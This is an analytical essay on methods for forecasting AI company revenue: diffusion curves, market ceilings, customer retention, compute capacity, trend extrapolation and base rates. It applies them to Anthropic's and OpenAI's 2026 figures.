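Countries make better analogies than products in one way, because the same technology reaches them at different times. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to the growth of wind and solar power in individual countries. At the steepest point of the typical curve, onshore wind gained 0.8% of a country's electricity supply a year, and solar gained 0.6%. Countries that started later did not reach higher peak growth rates, as they might have with better technology. This supports using leading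 countries as a guide to later ones.

The group measured the steepest slope because it is more stable than the ceiling. In the latest version of this work, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that estimates of L often shift a lot as new data arrive, while estimates of peak growth, k · L ÷ 4, hold up fairly well. Their method has four steps:

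1. They find the year in which each country's growth takes off, and discard the erratic data before it.
2. They fit curves to the remaining data to estimate k, and also peak growth in countries that have passed their midpoint.
3. They simulate 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each, cut the national histories short, and train a machine-learning model to predict the world's eventual growth from those partial histories.
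4. They give the trained model the real national data.

In a hindcast, Jakhmola and colleagues used data up to 2015 to forecast wind and solar power's shares of the world's electricity in 2023. They compared these forecasts with global exponential and logistic curves.

| Method | Onshore wind | Log error | Solar | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | −0.62 | 12% | −0.82 |
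| Logistic curve | 5% | +0.34 | 1.5% | +1.26 |
| Model using national data | 7.8% | −0.11 | 4.8% | +0.10 |
| Actual | 7% | | 5.3% | |

The ordinary logistic curve underestimated solar by a factor of 3.5, a larger error than the exponential curve's. Using national data nearly removed the error. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because Jakhmola and colleagues chose between versions of it by how well they did in hindcasts. But the new model also beat the simple curves on mobile phones, nuclear power and gas turbines, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

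For AI, industries or occupations could take the place of countries. Programmers adopted AI agents early, so the level where their spending settles would be a useful guide to what lawyers or accountants might spend later. But programmers' spending has to settle first, and the analogy may fail if AI is better at programming than at law.

### Stacked S-curves

Jakhmola and colleagues found that wind and solar power in many countries grow in pulses, slowing and then speeding up again. New subsidies or other policy changes can set off a pulse. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, growth was faster after the first pulse than during it. A forecaster who fitted one S-curve after the first pulse would have predicted a plateau just before the next rise. The researchers allow for this with a bilogistic curve, which is the sum of two logistic curves.

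Products can also grow this way, with each new product or capability starting its own S-curve. If each curve begins a year after the previous one and has a ceiling three times as high, total revenue triples every year, even though every curve levels off. This rate lasts only while new curves keep starting on schedule and each is larger than the last by the same factor. If one starts late, growth slows, and if no more follow, the total becomes an ordinary S-curve.

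Muller and Peres describe research by Stremersch, Muller and Peres (2009), who found that each new generation of a technology took off sooner than the last, but that the growth parameters stayed the same. If that holds for AI, successive waves would arrive closer together, and total growth could speed up without any single wave being steeper.

You and Bye interpret AI revenue this way. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a niche product, and the company reportedly earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 raised its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. They think coding agents may have started a second wave when the models became good enough, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In August 2026, they warned that this growth might slow within months. Further waves could come from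 agents that take on large projects or automate office work outside programming, but nobody knows how many waves remain.

Anthropic's slower growth between July and October and the report that OpenAI's run rate was flat in the autumn both fit a fading second wave. But a shortage of computing capacity could produce the same numbers, and Anthropic's 14% rise in October may mean that the wave will continue.

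### Better models and wider use

You and Bye separate two sources of revenue growth. Progress means the models improve, so customers can use them for more. Diffusion means more people and companies start using what the models can already do. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, while progress can keep adding revenue for as long as the models keep improving.

If models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly still grow for a while, because many potential customers have not yet adopted today's models. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and models stopped improving in August 2027, they expect that AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry. This forecast, which implies that wider use alone would more than triple revenue, is a judgement and is not based on a diffusion model.

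The forecast depends largely on whether every improvement starts a new diffusion curve. If it does, a forecaster should expect a series of curves, each adding to the last, and watch for the next capability. If people and companies instead adopt "AI" once, as they adopted the telephone, better models only speed up growth towards one ceiling. Customer records could help distinguish the two cases. A jump in spending by existing customers after a new model comes out suggests that growth comes from better models, while a steady arrival of new customers between releases suggests that it comes from diffusion. The test is imperfect because better models also attract new customers.

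### Why revenue can outgrow the number of users

The Bass model counts first purchases. According to Lilien and colleagues, it assumes that customers either adopt or don't, and that nobody buys again. Those assumptions suit a refrigerator in its first few years on the market but suit AI much less well, because a company that signs up for Claude may spend a little in the first month and a hundred times as much a year later.

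Revenue is the number of users multiplied by spending per user, so the log growth rates of the two add up to the log growth rate of revenue. If users rise from 50% to 90% of their ceiling, a factor of 1.8, while spending per user triples, revenue grows 5.4-fold even though user growth is slowing. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to user numbers and applied its shape to revenue would predict only 1.8-fold growth.

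Agents have raised spending per user because an agent can work for hours on one request, and usage fees rise with the amount of work. But spending per user can't rise forever, since a company has little reason to pay more for an AI model than the work is worth to it.

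## Limits set by market size and capacity

An S-curve needs a ceiling, and forecasters can seldom estimate it from early sales data. They can instead look at the number of customers, their budgets, and how much the company can supply. Sales will equal the smaller of what customers want to buy and what the company can supply, so a reliable estimate of either one gives a maximum.

Forecasting from capacity has a clear advantage over methods based on past growth because it accounts for how much a company will be able to supply. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so one that nobody has started building can't serve customers next year, however fast customer numbers have grown. How much an AI company can sell over the next twelve months therefore depends heavily on the data centre capacity it has already contracted for.

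### The size of the market

Top-down forecasts start from the total addressable market, the revenue a seller would have if it served the whole of the market it could serve. The forecaster then estimates how much of that market the company will win:

revenue = potential customers × share won × yearly price per customer

Suppose the world has 30 million programmers and a company sells coding agents to 40% of them for $2,000 a year each (invented figures). Its total addressable market is $60 billion a year, and its revenue is $24 billion.

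The price is often the hardest of the three to pin down. According to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), the price of sending text to leading AI models fell about 96% between February 2023 and October 2025. Revenue still grew because higher usage more than offset the lower prices. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is cutting prices by 30% to 50% a year. If prices fall 40% a year, usage has to grow by two-thirds every year to keep revenue level.

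In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, the company reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, rather than starting from what customers spend on software or AI subscriptions. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, explained the reasoning to Fortune: if Claude does a programmer's job from start to finish, the market for Claude is the market for programmers' labour.

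Critics thought the $30 trillion figure absurd. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, pointed out that the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* argued that Anthropic, like Uber and SpaceX before it, had defined its market so broadly that the number no longer constrained anything. Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement and pay more attention to nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade.

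Hickey's comparison is weaker than it looks, because the claim concerns the whole world, whose output is about $120 trillion. A better objection is that a seller can't charge the full value of the work its software does. An employer who pays $100,000 for a job has no reason to pay $100,000 for software that does it, and competition pushes the price down further, towards the cost of running the models.

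### Comparing the ceilings

Forecasters who reject the $30 trillion figure still need another one. The most cautious choice is the existing market for software sold by subscription over the internet, which *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* puts above $400 billion a year. Estimates of the AI market don't help, because four published for 2025 range from $37 billion to $1.48 trillion. The investment firm Menlo Ventures produced the lowest by asking American companies what they had deliberately spent on generative AI. The research firm Gartner produced the highest by counting the full price of every product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to the total.

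The highest ceilings are the world's wage bill and world output. Workers, including the self-employed, receive a little over half of world output, roughly $60 trillion. The table compares each ceiling with Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion and shows how long Anthropic would take to reach it if its revenue kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the pace from July to October.

| Possible ceiling | Size | Anthropic's share in October 2026 | Time to reach it |
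|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription software | $400 billion | 20% | 1.8 years |
| Gartner's AI spending | $1.48 trillion | 5.5% | 3.3 years |
| Anthropic's claimed market | $30 trillion | 0.27% | 6.7 years |
| World wage bill | about $60 trillion | 0.14% | 7.5 years |
| World output | $120 trillion | 0.07% | 8.3 years |

World output is 300 times the software market, yet at this pace Anthropic's revenue would reach it only six and a half years after matching the software market. So the growth has to slow substantially within a few years, even on the most generous assumptions. But none of these ceilings would stop Anthropic from doubling its revenue in the next year, so they help very little in forecasting its 2027 revenue.

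Software spending is probably too low a ceiling for revenue from coding agents. Companies can pay for the agents out of money they would otherwise have spent on salaries or contractors, and cheaper software may lead them to want much more of it. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* answers "probably a lot", though not necessarily of the kinds that have made money so far.

A forecaster could instead start from the wage bill and narrow it down. Suppose 40% of the $60 trillion pays for work done on computers, AI can do a quarter of that work, sellers charge a fifth of what the labour cost, and Anthropic wins 30% of the sales. Its ceiling would then be $360 billion. All four shares are guesses, and errors in them multiply. The ceiling would be $1.8 trillion if each share were too low by a factor of 1.5, and $71 billion, which Anthropic has already passed, if each were too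 high by the same factor.

Forecasters also often mistake the revenue an industry needs for the revenue it will get. According to Fortune, the consultancy Bain estimates that AI companies will need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to justify their spending on computing, and expects them to fall $800 billion short. The $2 trillion is based on what the companies plan to build, so it isn't evidence of what customers will pay.

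### Building revenue up from customers

Bottom-up forecasts start from the customers a company already has. The marketing scholars Daniel McCarthy and Peter Fader developed a version called customer-based corporate valuation, which relies on the customer figures that companies publish. The forecaster groups customers into cohorts according to when they joined, and estimates three quantities for each cohort:

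revenue = customers who joined × share still buying × average spending of those who remain

The forecast is the sum of all cohorts, including future ones. An S-curve can estimate the number of new customers in each future cohort.

Tracking customers by cohort shows how retention changes over time, which an average can hide. Suppose half of a company's new customers have a 95% chance of staying each year and the other half have a 50% chance. The company keeps 72.5% of the cohort in the first year and 79% of the remainder in the second, because a larger share of the remaining customers are loyal. A forecaster who applied the first year's rate to every later year would expect far too many departures.

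The method is harder to apply to a company that charges by usage. Unlike subscribers, its customers can leave without cancelling, so when one buys less, the forecaster has to work out whether the drop is permanent. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Rubio-Licht noted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026) that much of the company's revenue has no long-term contract behind it.

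### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year at the end of September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) reports from the prospectus that more than 1,900 customers spend at least $1 million a year and about 250 spend over $10 million. If each customer paid only the minimum for its group, they would bring in about $5 billion a year. The run rate was about $71 billion, so the customer counts don't explain most of the revenue.

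The prospectus also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This is what the customers of a year ago pay now divided by what they paid then, counting anyone who has left as zero.

Retention makes it possible to split the past year's growth into two parts:

revenue now = revenue a year ago × retention + revenue from newer customers

Anthropic's recognised revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.96 billion a year later. If the 900% retention figure applies to all of its customers, customers from the earlier quarter paid about $12.4 billion of the later total, or nearly three-quarters, and newer ones paid about $4.5 billion. This split is approximate because companies often calculate retention for only some of their customers.

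The growth in large customers and the retention figure overlap, because many of the 11,900 were presumably small customers a year earlier whose spending grew past $100,000. Multiplying the 12.5-fold rise in large customers by the ninefold rise in spending would give growth of more than 110-fold, when revenue rose about 12-fold.

### Why 900% retention can't last

Suppose a company employs 1,000 programmers at $200,000 each and spends $1 million a year on Claude, which is 0.5% of what it pays them. At 900% retention, that share would rise to 4.5% after one year, 40.5% after two and 365% after three. Long before then, the company would be paying more for AI than the work was worth.

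Anthropic's total third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, annualized. If its existing customers multiplied their spending by nine every year, they would pay $610 billion in 2027, $5.5 trillion in 2028 and $49 trillion in 2029, about 40% of world output.

Retention has probably fallen a long way already. The 900% figure covers twelve months that include the surge in the spring of 2026. Between July and October, Anthropic's run rate grew at a pace of 2.4-fold a year. Some of that growth came from new customers, so retention would be below 240% if that pace held for a year.

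The next table shows how much total revenue depends on this number. It assumes that newer customers bring in $18 billion a year, as they did in the past twelve months, and adds what current customers would pay.

| Net revenue retention over the next year | Annualised recognised revenue, third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $86 billion |
| 150% | $120 billion |
| 200% | $154 billion |
| 300% | $221 billion |
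| 900% | $628 billion |

Heavy users' spending hints at how far average spending could rise. The top 5% of users on Anthropic's enterprise plan who also use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 20 times as much as enterprise users who don't use it. Enterprise users without Claude Code average under $75 a month, so the heavy users spend up to about $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. That is well below a programmer's salary in a rich country, which leaves room for growth if ordinary users come to work the same way. But heavy users may have jobs that suit AI unusually well.

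The number of potential customers also limits growth. Another 12.5-fold rise would give Anthropic almost 150,000 customers paying $100,000 or more. Only about 20,000 American firms have 500 employees or more, so most of the new customers at that level would have to be foreign or fairly small firms. Anthropic will also lose some revenue, because between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy, and FutureSearch reports that the company is now cutting them off.

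### Computing capacity

Every answer from Claude takes computing time, so a fixed amount of capacity can serve only a certain amount of demand. Capacity multiplied by the revenue earned per unit of capacity therefore caps sales. Anthropic doesn't publish its capacity each quarter, but it does publish what it spends on computing, which gives a usable substitute:

revenue = spending on compute × revenue per compute dollar

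*AI* (Parekh, 2026) calculates the ratio for early 2025 from the prospectus, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it for the second quarter of 2026. The latest figure comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The figure for the third quarter of 2025 follows from the 382% growth in compute costs reported in *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (Caijing, 2026).

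| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | about $1.70 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose 4.8-fold and its revenue per compute dollar rose about 2.5-fold, which together produced the twelvefold rise in revenue. Growth in revenue per compute dollar has more obvious limits than growth in spending. Anthropic can raise revenue per compute dollar by moving computers from research and model training to serving paying customers, but only until few are left to move. After that, it has to raise prices or make its models cheaper to run.

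The drop to $1.70 may reflect higher compute prices rather than less paid work by Anthropic's computers. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than long-term ones. If short-term capacity costs 50% more (an invented figure), the $5.0 billion bought capacity that would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts. At long-term prices, revenue per compute dollar would have been $2.06, almost the same as in the second quarter. The second-quarter bill may also have included short-term capacity, so the true change is unclear.

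### What the orders allow

Anthropic has ordered far more capacity than it uses now. By November it had committed $69.8 billion to purchases and leases over the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly all for compute, compared with the $39.6 billion a year it was spending in the third quarter. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, that would support about $119 billion of revenue. At the second quarter's $2.08, it would support $145 billion. Much of the increase comes from SpaceX's AI business. Once it has delivered everything Anthropic ordered, which FutureSearch expects in December, its capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter, though that bill probably already included some of it.

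These figures are not a strict ceiling, because Anthropic can pay for more short-term capacity, as it did over the summer. EconoTimes also reports that arrangements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments over time. However, there may be little extra capacity to buy. According to an article on Brad DeLong's blog, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI chips and electricity to remain scarce through at least 2027.

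Orders for later years are large but less certain. Anthropic has committed about $447.5 billion to compute through 2030, which leaves about $116 billion a year after the first twelve months. At $1.70 of sales per dollar of compute, that would support just under $200 billion in sales a year, which matches the company's reported ambition for the end of the decade. The match is weak evidence for either number, since Anthropic presumably ordered capacity to fit its sales plan.

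Limits based on computing capacity can also change over several years. Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, added up Anthropic's deals and found that its capacity was set to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. Anthropic's revenue run rate was then $9 billion, or $4.5 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, 30 gigawatts would bring in $135 billion a year. Anthropic had already reached 60% of that revenue by October 2026, almost certainly with far less than 60% of the capacity. A compute limit is useful for forecasting a year or so ahead, because revenue per gigawatt can change only so much in that time. Over four years, the forecaster is mostly guessing at that ratio.

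### Scarce supply and sated demand

A revenue chart doesn't show whether growth slowed because a company ran out of capacity or because its customers have bought all they want, but the two causes lead to very different forecasts. Suppose two companies have each stopped growing at a run rate of $80 billion. The first is turning customers away and will double its capacity within a year, so its revenue could approach $160 billion. The second has idle computers, so new capacity would add to its costs without adding sales, and $80 billion may be its ceiling until it has something better to sell.

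Other evidence can help show whether capacity or demand is limiting a company's growth. A company short of capacity usually keeps its prices up, limits how much customers can use and pays extra for more computers. When demand runs out, discounts become more common, existing customers stop increasing their spending, and revenue per dollar spent on computing falls because computers sit idle.

Anthropic's third quarter offers evidence both for and against a capacity limit. The company says it has been operating short of compute, and its purchase of $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity suggests the same. But it also lowered prices, which is unusual in a shortage. Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen 52% instead of 47%, so they explain little of the slowdown from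 144% the quarter before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown more to Anthropic's products. He wrote that people disliked several of its Opus models, that its Fable model had problems with data retention and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic lost ground to a rival while the market kept growing, and a better model could restore its growth within months. He thought growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter. The 14% rise in the run rate in October fits that view, but it would also fit a shortage that eased as new capacity arrived.

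Misjudging whether scarce compute or weak demand held Anthropic back would be expensive, because about 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals that Tully examined cannot be cancelled. The SpaceX deliveries provide a test. If compute was scarce, revenue should jump as the new computers come into use, and revenue per compute dollar should hold steady or rise as the company replaces its short-term contracts. If demand was weak, the compute bill will grow faster than sales. The test is imperfect because Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November, and a jump in revenue could come from better software as easily as from more computers.

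## Continuing the trend until it bends

Trend continuation extends a company's recent log growth rate, so a forecaster needs only its revenue figures. Estimating how much the company can supply requires data on contracts, prices and revenue per unit of computing, and companies publish only some of that data.

The main advantage of continuing the trend is that the forecaster doesn't have to guess a ceiling. Proposed ceilings for AI revenue run from $400 billion to $120 trillion, and a forecaster who picks one that is too low will predict a slowdown years too early. Continuing the trend goes badly wrong only if growth changes before the forecast date.

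Many technology trends have also outlasted predictions of their end. Engineers have repeatedly expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stop within a few years. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades in the data Farmer and Lafond (2015) used in *How predictable is technological progress?* They studied 53 technologies and concluded that breaks in the trend happen, but are too small and rare to make forecasting hopeless. Experts can do worse than a simple trend. For several decades, their forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

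Knowing more about a technology may not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on how many units manufacturers had produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

For AI revenue, continuing the trend has so far worked better than expecting growth to slow. The combined growth that You and Bye measured for OpenAI and Anthropic sped up as the companies got bigger, so forecasts that assumed a slowdown would have been too low each time.

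### Fitting the line

Because steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each revenue figure and finds the line that passes closest to the points:

ln(revenue) = a + g · t

The slope, g, is the log growth rate. Two lines that meet at a break will fit better than one if growth has changed, but they almost always fit better even when the break is only noise. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for deciding when the improvement is large enough to justify adding a break.

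Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, to make this choice for OpenAI:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line, and k is the number of quantities the forecaster had to estimate. The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises with every added quantity, and the forecaster picks the model with the lower total. Epoch found a break in OpenAI's revenue growth at the end of 2023. Revenue grew 13.8-fold per year before the break and 3.2-fold per year afterwards, up to August 2025.

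Extending the second rate from $13 billion in August 2025 gives $41.6 billion a year later, when OpenAI's run rate was just over $40 billion. Extending it to the end of November 2026 gives $61 billion, but the reported run rate was about $50 billion.

The same test works on Anthropic's eight run-rate figures from the end of 2025 to 31 October 2026. The last column extends each fit by 14 months.

| Fit | Growth a year | BIC | Run rate at the end of 2027 |
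|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 13-fold | −20 | $2.1 trillion |
| Two rates, with a break in mid-May | 99-fold, then 3.3-fold | −42 | $330 billion |

The two extra parameters, a second slope and a break date, add 4 to the BIC, but the better fit lowers it by 26. The model with two growth rates therefore has a much better BIC, although eight data points are very few. Using two rates instead of one changes the forecast more than sixfold.

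### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Forecasters often defend a trend by quoting its R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. The single line through Anthropic's figures has a high R², 0.92, even though monthly growth fell by about four-fifths during the period. R² is high because revenue rose ninefold, and any rising line accounts for most of the variation in a climb that large.

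A high R² also can't distinguish exponential growth from the early part of an S-curve. In the earlier S-curve example, the invented company's revenue follows a logistic curve from $1 billion towards $100 billion. A straight line through the logarithms of its first three annual figures has an R² of 0.9999. Extended to year six, that line gives $580 billion, but the company's revenue is $88 billion.

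Ranges calculated from the fitted trend have the same weakness. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's later growth rate was 3.0-fold to 3.4-fold a year. Epoch calculated it by repeatedly resampling past data, so it reflects uncertainty about the old rate but not the chance that the rate will change. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found such intervals too narrow. They recommend hindcasts instead, which let a forecaster count how often the method would have failed.

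### How wide the error bars should be

A straight-line fit assumes that each miss is temporary, so if revenue is 20% above the line this month, it should later return to the line. This is seldom true of companies, because a company that wins a big customer usually keeps it and grows from the new level.

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift. In each period, the logarithm of the quantity changes by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up over time. The forecast starts from the logarithm of the latest figure and adds the drift once for every period ahead.

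Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. One is the future shocks. If each has a variance of K², then τ periods of them have a variance of τK². The other is that the forecaster had to estimate the drift from m past periods, which leaves an error with a variance of K²/m. She multiplies the drift by τ, so the variance of that error grows by τ². Added together:

variance of the log error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

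Uncertainty about the true growth rate matters as much as future shocks when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data reach back, and it matters more beyond that point.

For Anthropic, m is the ten months to 31 October 2026 and τ is the 14 months from then to the end of 2027. The bracket is 14 + 196/10, or 33.6, and 19.6 of that comes from uncertainty about the drift. Log revenue rose by an average of 0.22 a month, and K, the standard deviation of the monthly shocks, was about 0.17. The forecast's standard deviation is therefore 0.17 × √33.6, or about 1.0. K is an estimate too, so Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. An 80% interval then extends 1.38 standard deviations each way, from a quarter of the central forecast to four times it.

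| Data used | Drift a month | K | τ + τ²/m | Forecast for the end of 2027 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months, from the end of 2025 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 33.6 | $1.8 trillion | $440 billion to $7 trillion |
| Five months, from 28 May | 0.11 | 0.08 | 53.2 | $360 billion | $145 billion to $885 billion |

The first forecast is absurd because it assumes that growth will return to its early 2026 rate. The formula requires a constant drift, and Anthropic's has fallen. Using only the months since May gives a more sensible forecast, but with so little history the bracket rises to 53.2. The interval is narrower only because growth happened to be steadier in those months, and three gaps between published figures are too few to estimate K reliably.

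### The record of the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the past costs of technologies including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. From every possible starting year, they used five years of changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would.

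Once they adjusted for this clustering, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon, although they had chosen the strength of the adjustment to produce that match. Applying the same adjustment to Anthropic's figures since May widens the 80% interval to between $110 billion and $1.2 trillion.

Revenue forecasts will probably do worse than these cost forecasts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, including the years they were forecasting, so technologies whose progress stalled were less likely to remain in the test. They also warn that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does, and a company's revenue is more like production.

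They calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing 42.5% a year, as it had for three decades. At that rate it would have supplied about 6% of all energy in 2023. It supplied between 5% and 6% of electricity that year, or roughly 2% of all energy. The extrapolation, which they offered only for perspective, was about three times too high after ten years.

### Letting the growth rate shrink

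A forecaster can keep the trend but assume that it weakens. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the damped trend, which multiplies the growth rate by a damping factor, φ, in each period. Applied to the logarithm of revenue, the forecast is

ln(future revenue) = ln(latest revenue) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) · g

If φ is 1, growth never slows. If φ is 0.9, each month's growth rate is 10% lower than the last, and the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ), or 9, as the forecast extends further ahead. The table starts from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion and its average growth since 28 May.

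| φ | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Level at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $360 billion | none |
| 0.95 | $227 billion | $608 billion |
| 0.9 | $169 billion | $210 billion |
| 0.8 | $121 billion | $124 billion |

Damped growth follows a Gompertz curve, so it has the ceiling that trend continuation was meant to avoid. The forecaster now has to guess the damping factor, φ, instead of the size of the market. Anthropic's slowdown between the first quarter and the autumn implies a φ of about 0.8, but October's 14% rise would be far too fast for that path.

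Cape Fear Advisors ran into the same problem with the accounts in Anthropic's prospectus. They measured past growth in eight ways, and even the slowest rate gave about $193 billion in revenue for next year. Carrying forward the third quarter's slowdown gave $82 billion. They wrote that six quarters of history can't show which forecast is right.

For ordinary series, damping has a good record. Gardner and McKenzie tested it on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis, including 302 series of company sales. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% for the same method without it. The errors were almost equal one or two periods ahead, but the gap widened at longer horizons, where undamped trends tended to overshoot. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) cites twenty years of good results in later studies. *Why the damped trend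 works* (2011) attributes much of this success to the method's flexibility, because fitting φ and the other settings to each series often reduces it to a simpler method, such as a random walk or an undamped trend.

That flexibility matters for a fast-growing company. Gardner and McKenzie found that a rival commercial system, which damped every series, forecast far too low when the trend was strong. Their own method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and was no more accurate on yearly data than a straight line. Its advantage came from erratic monthly and quarterly data. Anthropic's revenue has both a strong trend and erratic monthly figures, so the competition results don't clearly show how much to damp it.

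### The trend has to end

The main objection to trend continuation is that it eventually produces impossible numbers. You and Bye calculate that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion, keeps tripling every year, which is close to tenfold every two years, it will match the current world economy in about six years. They call the calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Growth must slow before then unless AI has transformed the economy it sells to. In 1883, Mark Twain made fun of such reasoning by taking the Mississippi's shortening over 176 years and extending the trend a million years into the past.

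The objection is correct, but we can't tell from it when the trend will bend. Any company that kept growing faster than the world economy would eventually overtake it. A restaurant chain with sales of $4 billion and growth of 15% a year would match the size of today's world economy in about 74 years, but that is no reason to doubt a forecast of 15% growth next year.

A limit affects short forecasts when it is close. Suppose threefold growth is equally likely to end in any month before the two companies reach their limit. If the limit is world output of $120 trillion, they would reach it 77 months after August 2026, and the trend has an 18% chance of ending within the first 14 months. If the limit is Gartner's $1.48 trillion estimate of AI spending, they would reach it after 29 months, and the chance is 48%. People may therefore disagree about the next year's growth because they assume different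 limits.

Without a date for the bend, the forecaster has to recognise it from the data and can easily call it too soon. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, published on 15 October 2026, the former Wall Street analyst Blodget (2026) worked out from quarterly revenue that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. Ehsan calculated that by the end of October the run rate had risen by $10 billion.

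A forecaster can use the size of the monthly shocks to judge how long to wait before deciding that the trend has bent. If growth averages 0.11 a month and K is 0.08, a month without growth should happen about one time in ten even if the trend is intact. Two months with no net growth should happen about three times in a hundred, or somewhat more often if bad months cluster. If she waits for two such months, she will raise few false alarms, but by then her old forecast will already be about 24% too high.

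## How much the lack of a precedent proves

If Anthropic's recent growth continued for another two or three years, the company would do something that no company of its size has done. Forecasters who trust base rates take that as near-proof that it won't happen. Their opponents reply that every record was unprecedented until somebody set it. The statistical part of this dispute has an answer.

The best-documented case of a growth target with no precedent is OpenAI's five-year plan, which required growth of 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan looked at 18,897 five-year records and found no company that had grown that fast.

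### What a count of zero supports

Suppose every case has the same chance, p, of producing some event. The probability that none of N cases produces it is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N and is lower for any larger p. Statisticians call the use of 3/N as an upper limit on p the rule of three. For example, if none of 300 patients has had a side effect, the true rate is probably below 1%.

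Laplace's rule gives a best guess for p, the probability of the event in any one case, while the rule of three gives an upper bound. Laplace's rule assumes at the outset that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N cases without the event, it estimates p as 1/(N + 2).

Both rules assume that the N cases are independent, but the 18,897 records are not. They come from 2,229 companies, an average of about 8.5 records each. A company's five-year records starting in 1990 and 1991 share four years, so the second adds little information. Using the number of companies as N is safer, though slightly too strict, because some companies stayed in the class long enough to supply two or three separate five-year periods.

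| Cases without the event | Upper bound | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18,897 five-year records | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 2,229 separate companies | 0.13% | 0.045% |
| 20 companies | 14% | 4.5% |
| 5 companies | 45% | 14% |

Mauboussin and Callahan write that both rules put the chance below 0.1%. The rule of three does so only if overlapping records are counted as separate cases.

The last two rows show why opponents of base rates are unimpressed by large samples. Most of the 2,229 companies were growing at around 7% a year, so their failure to double every year is little evidence about a company that has just grown 250%. The informative cases are those that had already had such a year. If there were only 20 of them (an invented figure), finding no successes would be compatible with a 14% chance of success. The lack of a precedent is therefore strong evidence about a company picked at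 random from the class, but much weaker evidence about one picked for its explosive growth.

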